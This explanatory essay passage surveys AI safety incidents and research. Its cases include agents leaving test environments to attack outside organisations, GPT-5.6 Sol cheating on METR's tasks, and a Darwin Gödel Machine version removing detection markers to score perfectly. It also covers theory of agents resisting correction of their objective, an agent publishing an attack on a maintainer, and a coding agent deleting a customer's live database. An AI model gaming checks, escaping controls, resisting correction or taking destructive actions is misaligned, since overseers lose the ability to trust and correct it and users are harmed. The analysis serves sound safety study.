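Cutting the computers off from the internet entirely would be a stronger barrier. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that staff would then practically have to work inside the data centres, which would be expensive. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also quoted by Financiarul, objects that agents learning real work may need the internet and hundreds of software tools, and that a test loses much of its value without a realistic environment. By mid-October, Fortune was describing the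 intrusion as one of more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

### How cheating distorts a measurement

Cheating makes the results of tests like ExploitGym unreliable. The flag is a proxy for skill in exploiting a given flaw in a program, so an agent that obtains it some other way scores as if it had that skill. It is unclear how many agents did this in July, because a large group of runs stopped suddenly on 12 July and the investigators did not closely examine the agents' final submissions.

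Two weeks before the intrusion, METR had run into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

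METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A smaller example shows why none of these treatments is satisfactory. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 71 per cent (50 out of 70) if the tester leaves out the 30 tasks. The tester wants to know how many of those 30 the model could have solved honestly, but cannot work this out from the results. Leaving out the 30 tasks would give a fair estimate only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks.

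The time horizon estimate magnifies these differences because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That was reasonable, but a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also have cheated on the other tests, so those scores need the same scrutiny.

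METR also found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too, and it cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use. The July intrusion weakens that argument, because the agents spent days planning and carrying it out during research runs. OpenAI later explained that it had monitored agents' reasoning much less in those runs than in internal coding work.

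METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Financiarul reports that in an outside evaluation of GPT-6 Astra by Apollo Research, the model's reasoning described the situation as a test in about 41 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on how much reasoning was allowed. A low rate of cheating in tests might therefore not carry over to real use.

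## Systems that modify themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine and agents with memory

Some agents rewrite their own programs or keep notes that affect their later work, so earlier test results may no longer apply to them. When Horvitz told the Senate in 2016 that people feared such self-modifying systems, he had few working examples to cite. Researchers have since built several and measured how they change.

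### What a system can change

A shop's agent that answers customers' emails could change its code by writing itself a small program for looking up orders. It could change its instructions by editing the file that tells it how to behave, or add to its memory by saving a note that a certain customer likes short replies. It could change its model's parameters by training the model on its own past replies. It could also replace its objective, for example by counting the complaints it has closed instead of those it has solved.

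Code, instructions and notes are text, so a person can read a change and undo it. After a change to the parameters, developers can restore an earlier copy but cannot read what changed. An objective can be stored in any of these places, or outside the system in a program that the developers run. A system can rewrite its objective only if it has access to the place where the objective is stored.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

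In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody could build a practical version, because such proofs are infeasible for most real changes. For example, an extra tool may help one language model and confuse another, and engineers have to try it to find out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test.

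Their machine starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model's parameters stay fixed, and only the code around the model can change. Each round has three steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
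2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes one improvement and writes it into its code, which makes a new version.
3. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions go on to a total of 200.

Every version in the archive, including the weak ones, keeps some chance of becoming a parent. This proved useful in the main run, where two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their own parents.

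The run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. Such a gap is expected, because the researchers picked the version that had done best on those 50 tasks, and part of its lead was probably luck. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat too high for the same reason, though it is based on more tasks.

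The improvements were ordinary engineering. Later versions could view a few lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Much of the improvement carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original.

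Two control runs, each without one of the machine's main parts, finished with lower scores than the full machine. In the first, the original agent wrote every change, so the agent making the changes never improved, although the versions it produced could get better at programming. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which supports the idea that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. The second control had no archive. Each version built on the latest one that still worked, so a bad change held back every version after it.

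Programming suits this loop unusually well because an agent that rewrites its own code is doing a programming task. Getting better at diagnosing illnesses, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

### A perfect score from a missing marker

Zhang and colleagues also used the machine to try to fix a fault in the agent. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a command and its result without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

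To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text that the model had written itself, the model must have been imitating a tool call. A version could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, the first for avoiding imitations and the second for using real tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, one version reached an average of 1.67 without cheating. The approaches tried in its line included deleting any reported tool call that had not taken place. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the markers, which its instructions said not to touch. This left the detector with nothing to find but did not fix the underlying fault.

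This is a case of gaming the objective through self-modification. The new version altered only the evidence that the detector relied on, leaving the objective and the detector unchanged. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, having found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", as a programmer might describe routine tidying. It is hard to tell from this whether the model meant to defeat the detector. Anyone choosing a version by score would have picked the cheating version over the honest one. The machine also favours high scorers as parents, whatever the model intended, so a trick that arose by accident could spread to a whole line of descendants.

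Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also kept the archive and the rule for picking parents out of the agents' reach. Other systems are less restricted. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is, so a mediocre version with promising descendants can count for more than a strong one without them. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so there is no natural pause to test a change before it is used. None of these designs requires retraining the underlying model, which Zhang and colleagues put off because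 of its cost.

### When an agent would replace its objective

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not rewrite the program that scored it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what an agent would do if it could. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues found that this is true only of agents that value the future in a particular way.

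They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its objective with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board. Using this command is easier than playing good chess, which is what the designers wanted the agent to do.

Some invented numbers show why the agent's way of valuing the future matters. Let honest work be worth 0.6 at each step by the agent's present objective. The replacement would report 1 at each step, but what the agent would then do is worth 0 by the present objective. Let the agent also prefer early rewards to late ones, so that each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. A constant value of u per step then adds up to

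u + 0.9u + 0.81u + … = u / (1 − 0.9) = 10u.

| How the agent values its future | Keep the objective | Replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever objective it will then hold | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its present objective, assuming its behaviour will stay the same | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| By its present objective, allowing for its changed behaviour | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic, and prove a general result for each. A hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt an objective that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent has no reason to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but every later version will serve the original objective as well as the first would have.

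The proof for the realistic agent relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know how each modification would affect its later behaviour, and it must choose the best action given its beliefs. Its beliefs and objectives must depend only on events in the world, not on the modifications themselves. Nobody else may modify the agent. The proof also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, which is conservative because a real system would have fewer opportunities to modify itself.

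The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent would leave its objective alone, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won. The removal of the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine is more like this tampering than like a change of objective. An agent that met all of Everitt's assumptions could still have removed the markers if its objective was to get a high score from the detector.

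A trained language model may not meet the assumptions. It generally has no separate objective that it consults, and its training does not guarantee that it will work out how a change today would affect its decisions next month. Training may simply have rewarded it for saving useful-looking notes when asked. A model that saves a note without foreseeing its effect is close to the ignorant agent, which gets into trouble by accident.

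Even the realistic agent is safe only if its objective was right to begin with. If its designers had specified the wrong objective and wanted to correct it, the agent would count the correction as a loss and resist it, just as it rejects the replacement in the table. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent meant to learn its objective gradually might modify itself to stop learning, so that it keeps its current objective. It might also stop exploring unfamiliar options if exploring reduces its short-term reward.

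### Notes that wear down refusals

Most agents that change themselves today do it in a simpler way, by learning from their own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this kind of learning makes agents less safe. The paper mostly covers harm that arises without an attacker, which it calls "misevolution", while the earlier tests by Microsoft's red team involved memories that an attacker had planted.

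In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. It used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model whose parameters did not change. The researchers then gave the agent requests for harmful software, once without the strategies and once with them in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered the refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, even though they came from repairing ordinary software. The share of requests that produced working harmful results rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases, so the drop in refusals overstates the practical harm.

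In a second experiment, agents learned the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. One medical agent had a record of good ratings for calming patients down. When a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases on average when given such histories, and in none when the histories were removed.

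Like ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, the feedback in these histories was a poor proxy for good service. The ratings harmed ChatGPT's behaviour during training, whereas these agents learned the bad behaviour from their notes while in use. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 71.8 per cent shows how strongly models follow such a record, not how often a working agent would build one up.

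A simulation suggests how this could happen. A customer-service agent started out without these habits and handled 100 rounds of requests. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on the same ten questions. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but much worse by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, and the customer rated it highly. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten questions make a coarse test, but the agent's log supports this account.

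### Training, tools and workflows

Changes to parameters had a slower effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model makes up programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every model gave fewer safe answers afterwards. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined gradually, with no single event to explain it. The self-made tasks contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer also lost some of its caution. Before the training it had refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords, and afterwards it did neither.

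Agents can also weaken themselves with the tools they write. In 25 test cases, an agent first got a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the program it wrote as a tool. It then got a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of these second jobs ended unsafely, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. Sometimes the saved tool was faulty, and sometimes it was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. An agent that wrote a new program for each job could make the same mistakes, but an agent that saves a faulty tool repeats the mistake every time it uses that tool.

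The agents were even less careful with other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and even the most cautious of six models refused to adopt the software in only 7.28 per cent of cases.

An agent's workflow, the order in which it carries out the steps of a job, can also become less safe as the agent gets better at the job. The researchers let a program called AFlow adjust a workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on programming problems. The final workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three independent answers and had a model combine them or choose among them. Yet the rate at which the system refused requests for harmful software fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, because the last step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine also arrived at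 the method of making several attempts and choosing the best. Because this method does help with ordinary work, safety can fall in this way without anyone designing the system badly.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of these problems. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. For the workflow, they told the model in the last step to pay attention to safety.

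| Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, coding agent with memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Unsafe choices, agents with past ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Refusals, optimised workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each remedy recovered only part of the loss. For a model that had trained itself, a further round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. A direct instruction to check for danger worked better against malicious software, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate from 2.70 to 68.5 per cent.

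The results agree in direction across four different kinds of change, which supports a general tendency better than any single figure does. The size of the effect is less certain. Shao and colleagues tested only one to three designs for each kind of change, and AI models judged many of the outcomes. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and several were small. A newer model with firmer refusals might lose less, although the 480-billion-parameter model lost a great deal despite refusing almost everything at the start.

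### An instruction file with no history

In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. The agent's operator had built it with OpenClaw, a free framework that stores an agent's character and rules in a file called SOUL.md.

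The file in use at the time appears in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The file described the agent as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let people intimidate it. It also included "This file is yours to evolve." If the agent had added the aggressive lines itself, this would be a clear case of self-modification leading to public harm.

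The case cannot count as confirmed self-modification, because the published text shows the file on only one day and does not show who wrote it. The invitation to edit the file comes from OpenClaw's standard template, so it is not evidence that this agent made any edits. Before the operator came forward, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) offered two explanations, that someone had told the agent to retaliate or that the agent had arrived at this behaviour by repeatedly editing its own goals. Shambaugh asked to see the file's history. The operator later published the text, denied having ordered the attack, and could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the lines.

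### Records, repeated tests and locked parts

Anyone with a record of every change could have answered Shambaugh's question in minutes. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard*, for example, plots each time the agents in a study wrote to their instruction or memory files, with the time, the agent and the amount of text. With a record like this, an operator can find out when a line appeared and restore the file as it was before. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine recorded changes to code in the same way, so the researchers could see exactly how the perfect score had come about.

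Restoring an earlier version does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as paying out refunds. Someone also has to read the record and recognise the harmful change. Removing the markers looked like tidying, and the AFlow workflow looked harmless even to people searching for a problem. OpenClaw's template instructs the agent to tell its user when it edits the file. This takes little effort and probably helps, but an agent can disobey an instruction, as one version produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

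Developers can also retest a system after each change. The test has to cover more than the ability the change was meant to improve, because the coding agent and the AFlow workflow both got better at their jobs while they refused less. Comparing the system only with its previous version can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose an agent refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and loses one percentage point with every update. An alarm set to go off when refusals drop three points below the previous version would not go off in twenty updates, although the rate would have fallen to 75 per cent. If the comparison were with the original version, the alarm would go off at the third update.

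Small changes are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 95 per cent, a test with 50 requests has a standard error of about 3 points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, but most operators would not pay to run that many after every saved note. They could test at intervals, but the customer-service agent went from sound to unsafe within ten rounds, so testing every ten rounds could have revealed this several rounds late.

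The strongest remedy is to prevent the system from modifying some of its parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting a part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. This would also help with Everitt's realistic agents, which would otherwise have a reason to disable anything that could change their objective. The protected part has to include everything the evaluation depends on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could not modify the detector, but it could modify the code that wrote the markers, and that was enough to make the detector useless. Hyperagents and similar systems make such a boundary harder to draw, since they are built to edit the machinery that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed.

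Operators usually give an agent a memory so that it can learn, and locking the memory altogether would prevent that. A compromise would be to let the agent save facts, such as a customer's address, but not rules, such as "always offer a refund". However, the two are hard to separate in ordinary language, because a statement of fact can also suggest a rule. A note that a customer gave a high rating after a refund is accurate, but an experience of this kind misled the customer-service agent.

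## Conditions nobody modelled: driverless cars in a power cut

On the evening of 20 December 2025, driverless taxis owned by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, stood still at junctions across San Francisco while the traffic lights were out. Waymo had prepared the cars for a dark traffic light, but apparently not for a whole fleet meeting thousands of them on the same day. Nobody had attacked the cars, and they had not modified themselves.

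### The evening of 20 December

That Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should go. The staff send back advice on the safest action but do not steer, and the car then usually proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

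Waymo published its explanation within days, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout, but that the requests overloaded the system as the outage went on into the evening. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes this as the number available at any one time for the whole fleet of more than 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas.

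The mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), help establish when the events happened. At 4 p.m. Waymo told a newspaper that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all the places the mayor had listed were clear. The service resumed on Sunday. Most electricity customers had power again by midday that day, though some waited until Monday.

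Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes in the affected area, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo says only just over 800 entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

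CBS News reported instead that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Either a lost connection or a long queue would leave a car waiting for an answer, and both may have occurred. But Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline. A lost connection to the cars would not explain that delay, so the queue was probably a large part of the problem. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot check how the stoppages built up.

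### What changed afterwards

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It said it would send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By March it had also adjusted the driving software, given hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

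In January 2026, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of two state agencies that regulate Waymo, asked the company how many stoppages there had been and how long they had lasted. In August the commission let Waymo expand to 18 counties, as Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports. Commission staff had first asked for more information on rider safety during disruptions, according to the approval letter (CPUC, 2026).

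The Department of Motor Vehicles has adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a request. The rules also set standards for remote staff. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* dates the proposal to October 2025, so the power cut did not prompt them. Neither agency appears to have published a finding on its cause. The department ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to construction zones.

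Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

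### How every part can work while the fleet fails

An example with invented numbers shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in a blacked-out district and each meets a dark signal every five minutes, which makes 200 encounters a minute. If cars ask for help in one encounter out of ten, the remote staff receive 20 requests a minute. If the staff can answer only 10 a minute, 600 requests are waiting after an hour, and a car that asks for help then will wait an hour for an answer.

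This calculation overstates the queue somewhat, because a waiting car meets no more signals and so sends no more requests. With that correction, about 350 cars are waiting after an hour. The number eventually levels off at 500, because the other 500 cars send 10 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer.

| Cars in the district | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting after an hour | Cars waiting eventually |
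|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | 15 | 175 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 350 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1,050 | 1,500 |

The staff in this example can keep 500 cars moving, and every car beyond that adds one to the queue, even though no car makes a mistake and no member of staff works too slowly. A company that had seen only small power cuts would have had no queue to learn from. The table uses averages, so it leaves out the short queues that irregular arrivals would cause even with fewer than 500 cars.

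Experience of ordinary days is just as misleading. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help for one minute in every 1,000, independently of the others. On average one car needs help at any moment, and more than five need it at once only about 0.06 per cent of the time, so five assistants would seem ample. But a power cut affects all the cars together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the calculation no longer applies.

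Copies of one program are especially prone to it, because a situation that makes one car hesitate will make many hesitate. At a dark junction, some human drivers go too soon and others wait too long, but they do not all need an answer from the same 70 people. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar worry about autonomous weapons, where a single flaw copied across a robot force could be devastating. However, one software update can also correct every car.

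The harm depends on where the cars wait. A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the kerb. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the stopped cars in San Francisco show why the industry's standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as one. In the invented example, 350 cars waiting at the kerb would inconvenience their passengers but leave the road open for an ambulance. CBS News reports that most of Waymo's cars did pull over and park.

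### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. A known unknown is something a system's model represents as uncertain. For example, a car at a dark junction cannot predict with certainty whether an approaching van will stop, but it can estimate the probability and wait if the risk is too high. An unknown unknown is something the model leaves out, so the system cannot assign it a probability. If a car's software assumes that staff will answer within seconds, it cannot compare a 50-minute wait with pulling over.

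More careful engineering would reduce such gaps but could not remove them all, because even a simple action depends on countless conditions. In Dietterich's example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tailpipe, among other things. A complete model would also be impractical to train. As a rough rule, a learned model's error is proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model twice as complex needs about twice as much data to do equally well.

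In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) separated what designers know from the smaller part of it that their system can represent. Waymo knew about power cuts and had a rule for dark signals. The system seems to have lacked an estimate of how many requests a large power cut would produce, though anyone with the fleet's figures could have made one by multiplication. By Dietterich's definition this was still an unknown unknown for the system, but that is a weak excuse for the company. Waymo has not published its staffing plans, so we cannot rule out that it foresaw the queue and accepted the risk.

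### When the mix of inputs changes

Distribution shift is a difference between how often each kind of input occurs in a model's training data and how often it occurs in use. Dietterich points out that learning theory guarantees a model's accuracy only when the two distributions are the same.

A shift can cause trouble even if every input is of a familiar kind. Suppose cars request help at 0.1 per cent of working signals and 10 per cent of dark ones, and one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day. They then request help at about 0.11 per cent of all signals. If half the signals go dark, the rate rises to 5.05 per cent, about 46 times as high, although the cars respond to each kind of signal as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs while the right response to each stays the same. Established methods can adapt a model to it, but they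 would not have fixed a shortage of staff.

Inputs of a kind absent from the training data are harder to handle. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a program to identify 54 groups of stream insects from photographs. It did well on test pictures of those groups. But real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups.

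### Wider models and second opinions

Waymo's main remedy is what Dietterich calls expanding the model. A car with information that the power is out across the district can treat its sensor data as more reliable. In the invented example, if the share of cars asking for help fell from one in ten to one in 25, the staff would get 8 requests a minute and could answer them all. Expanding the model would probably have helped more than any other change to the cars.

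But each addition covers only what the designers thought of adding. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, a situation in which information about power cuts was no use. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Dietterich also warns that anything added to a model may be wrong and can cause errors in the reasoning built on it. For instance, an outage map that was an hour out of date could make a car's estimates overconfident.

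Dietterich also recommends causal models, which represent what causes what, not just what tends to occur together. They carry over better to new situations as long as the same causes apply. A model of the whole service that linked a substation fire to dark traffic signals, and dark signals to requests for help, could have predicted the spike while the early stages were still going well.

Another approach is to combine several independent methods, so that one can succeed where another fails. Dietterich's example is SATzilla, a program that chooses among different solvers for logic problems. On a set of 1,490 problems, with 20 minutes allowed for each, it solved 92 per cent, while the best single solver solved 80 per cent. However, a solver can check whether its answer is correct, which a car's vision program usually cannot do.

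Several independent models in each car might have resolved some uncertain cases without a call to the staff. But if every car carried the same set of models, the cars could still have all failed in the same way. Running different software in different parts of the fleet would reduce that risk, but the company would have to test every version. It would be easier to give each car a second course of action, such as pulling over if the staff don't answer within 30 seconds.

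### Detecting the unfamiliar

An anomaly detector scores how much an input differs from the training examples. If the score is above a threshold, the system does not act on its own judgement. Waymo's confirmation requests served much the same purpose, since an unsure car did not simply go ahead. More sensitive detectors in the cars would have made the problem on 20 December worse, because each extra detection would have added a request to the queue.

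Detectors also make many errors. When Dietterich's group had the insect program reject pictures it was unsure about, it wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the familiar insects and accepted 20 per cent of the unfamiliar objects. In another test, a detector learned the letters A and B and was meant to recognise all other letters as new. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

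Dietterich's 2024 talk reviews newer results. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen new input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one experiment on small photographs, a network learned 80 categories and then saw 20 new ones. Two methods based on distance from the training examples scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. The best method treats a weak response to all the known categories as a sign that the input is new. It scored 0.72 in this experiment and between 0.73 and 0.91 in others.

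Dietterich and a colleague found that the method mostly detects when familiar features are absent, not when new ones are present. It would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, and it might raise a false alarm over an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree. The method might well flag a dark traffic signal because the usual light is missing, but a picture of one junction does not show that the rest of the district is dark too.

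Even a much better detector, one that wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of familiar signals, would take up all of the staff's time on an ordinary day. The 1,000 cars in the example meet 200 signals a minute, so they would send 10 unnecessary requests a minute. Dietterich expected models trained on far broader data to represent unfamiliar objects better, though he cautioned that what such models learn may be unreliable. The systems of 2026 may do better than these figures suggest.

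### Monitoring the whole fleet

Detection is easier when many inputs can be seen together. In change-point detection, a program looks for a difference between the most recent observations and those just before them. It has to wait for enough observations to accumulate, so it can't help the first car at a dark junction. Across a fleet, however, a jump from a few dark signals an hour to 200 a minute would be obvious almost immediately.

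Waymo didn't need an alarm to detect the power cut, since it told a newspaper at 4 p.m. that it was monitoring the situation. It kept the service running for two more hours. One of its managers told the hearing that it had not paused the service at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. The company had also relied on the utility's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic. A rule fixed in advance could have avoided that delay. In the invented example, 50 cars are waiting after about five minutes, so a rule to accept no new trips once more than 50 cars are waiting would take effect long before the queue reached the hundreds. The rule would also leave people without a taxi on an evening when some public transport had stopped too.

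Dietterich's 2024 talk describes organisations that run dangerous systems safely by treating every near miss as a symptom. A near miss can be hard to see in the records. If a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, the car may log that it kept the required distance. The smaller power cuts that Waymo had handled could have been near misses of this kind. In the invented example, 250 cars cause no queue but already take up half the staff's capacity. A company that tracked this share as well as waiting times could have estimated how large a power cut its staff could handle.

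Waymo had more warning when heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and the water or some other fault disabled a second. The smaller fleet probably helped, but Waymo could not prepare in this way for a substation fire, which happens without warning.

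## Damage the objective does not mention: a coding agent deletes a live database

The San Francisco power cut was an outside event that affected Waymo's cars, but designers can also overlook a system's effects on its surroundings. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer who had told it not to change anything. Replit's customers build software by describing what they want in plain language.

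### What happened to the data

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. He was building an app for the community and posting about his progress. According to SaaStr, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the app's database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

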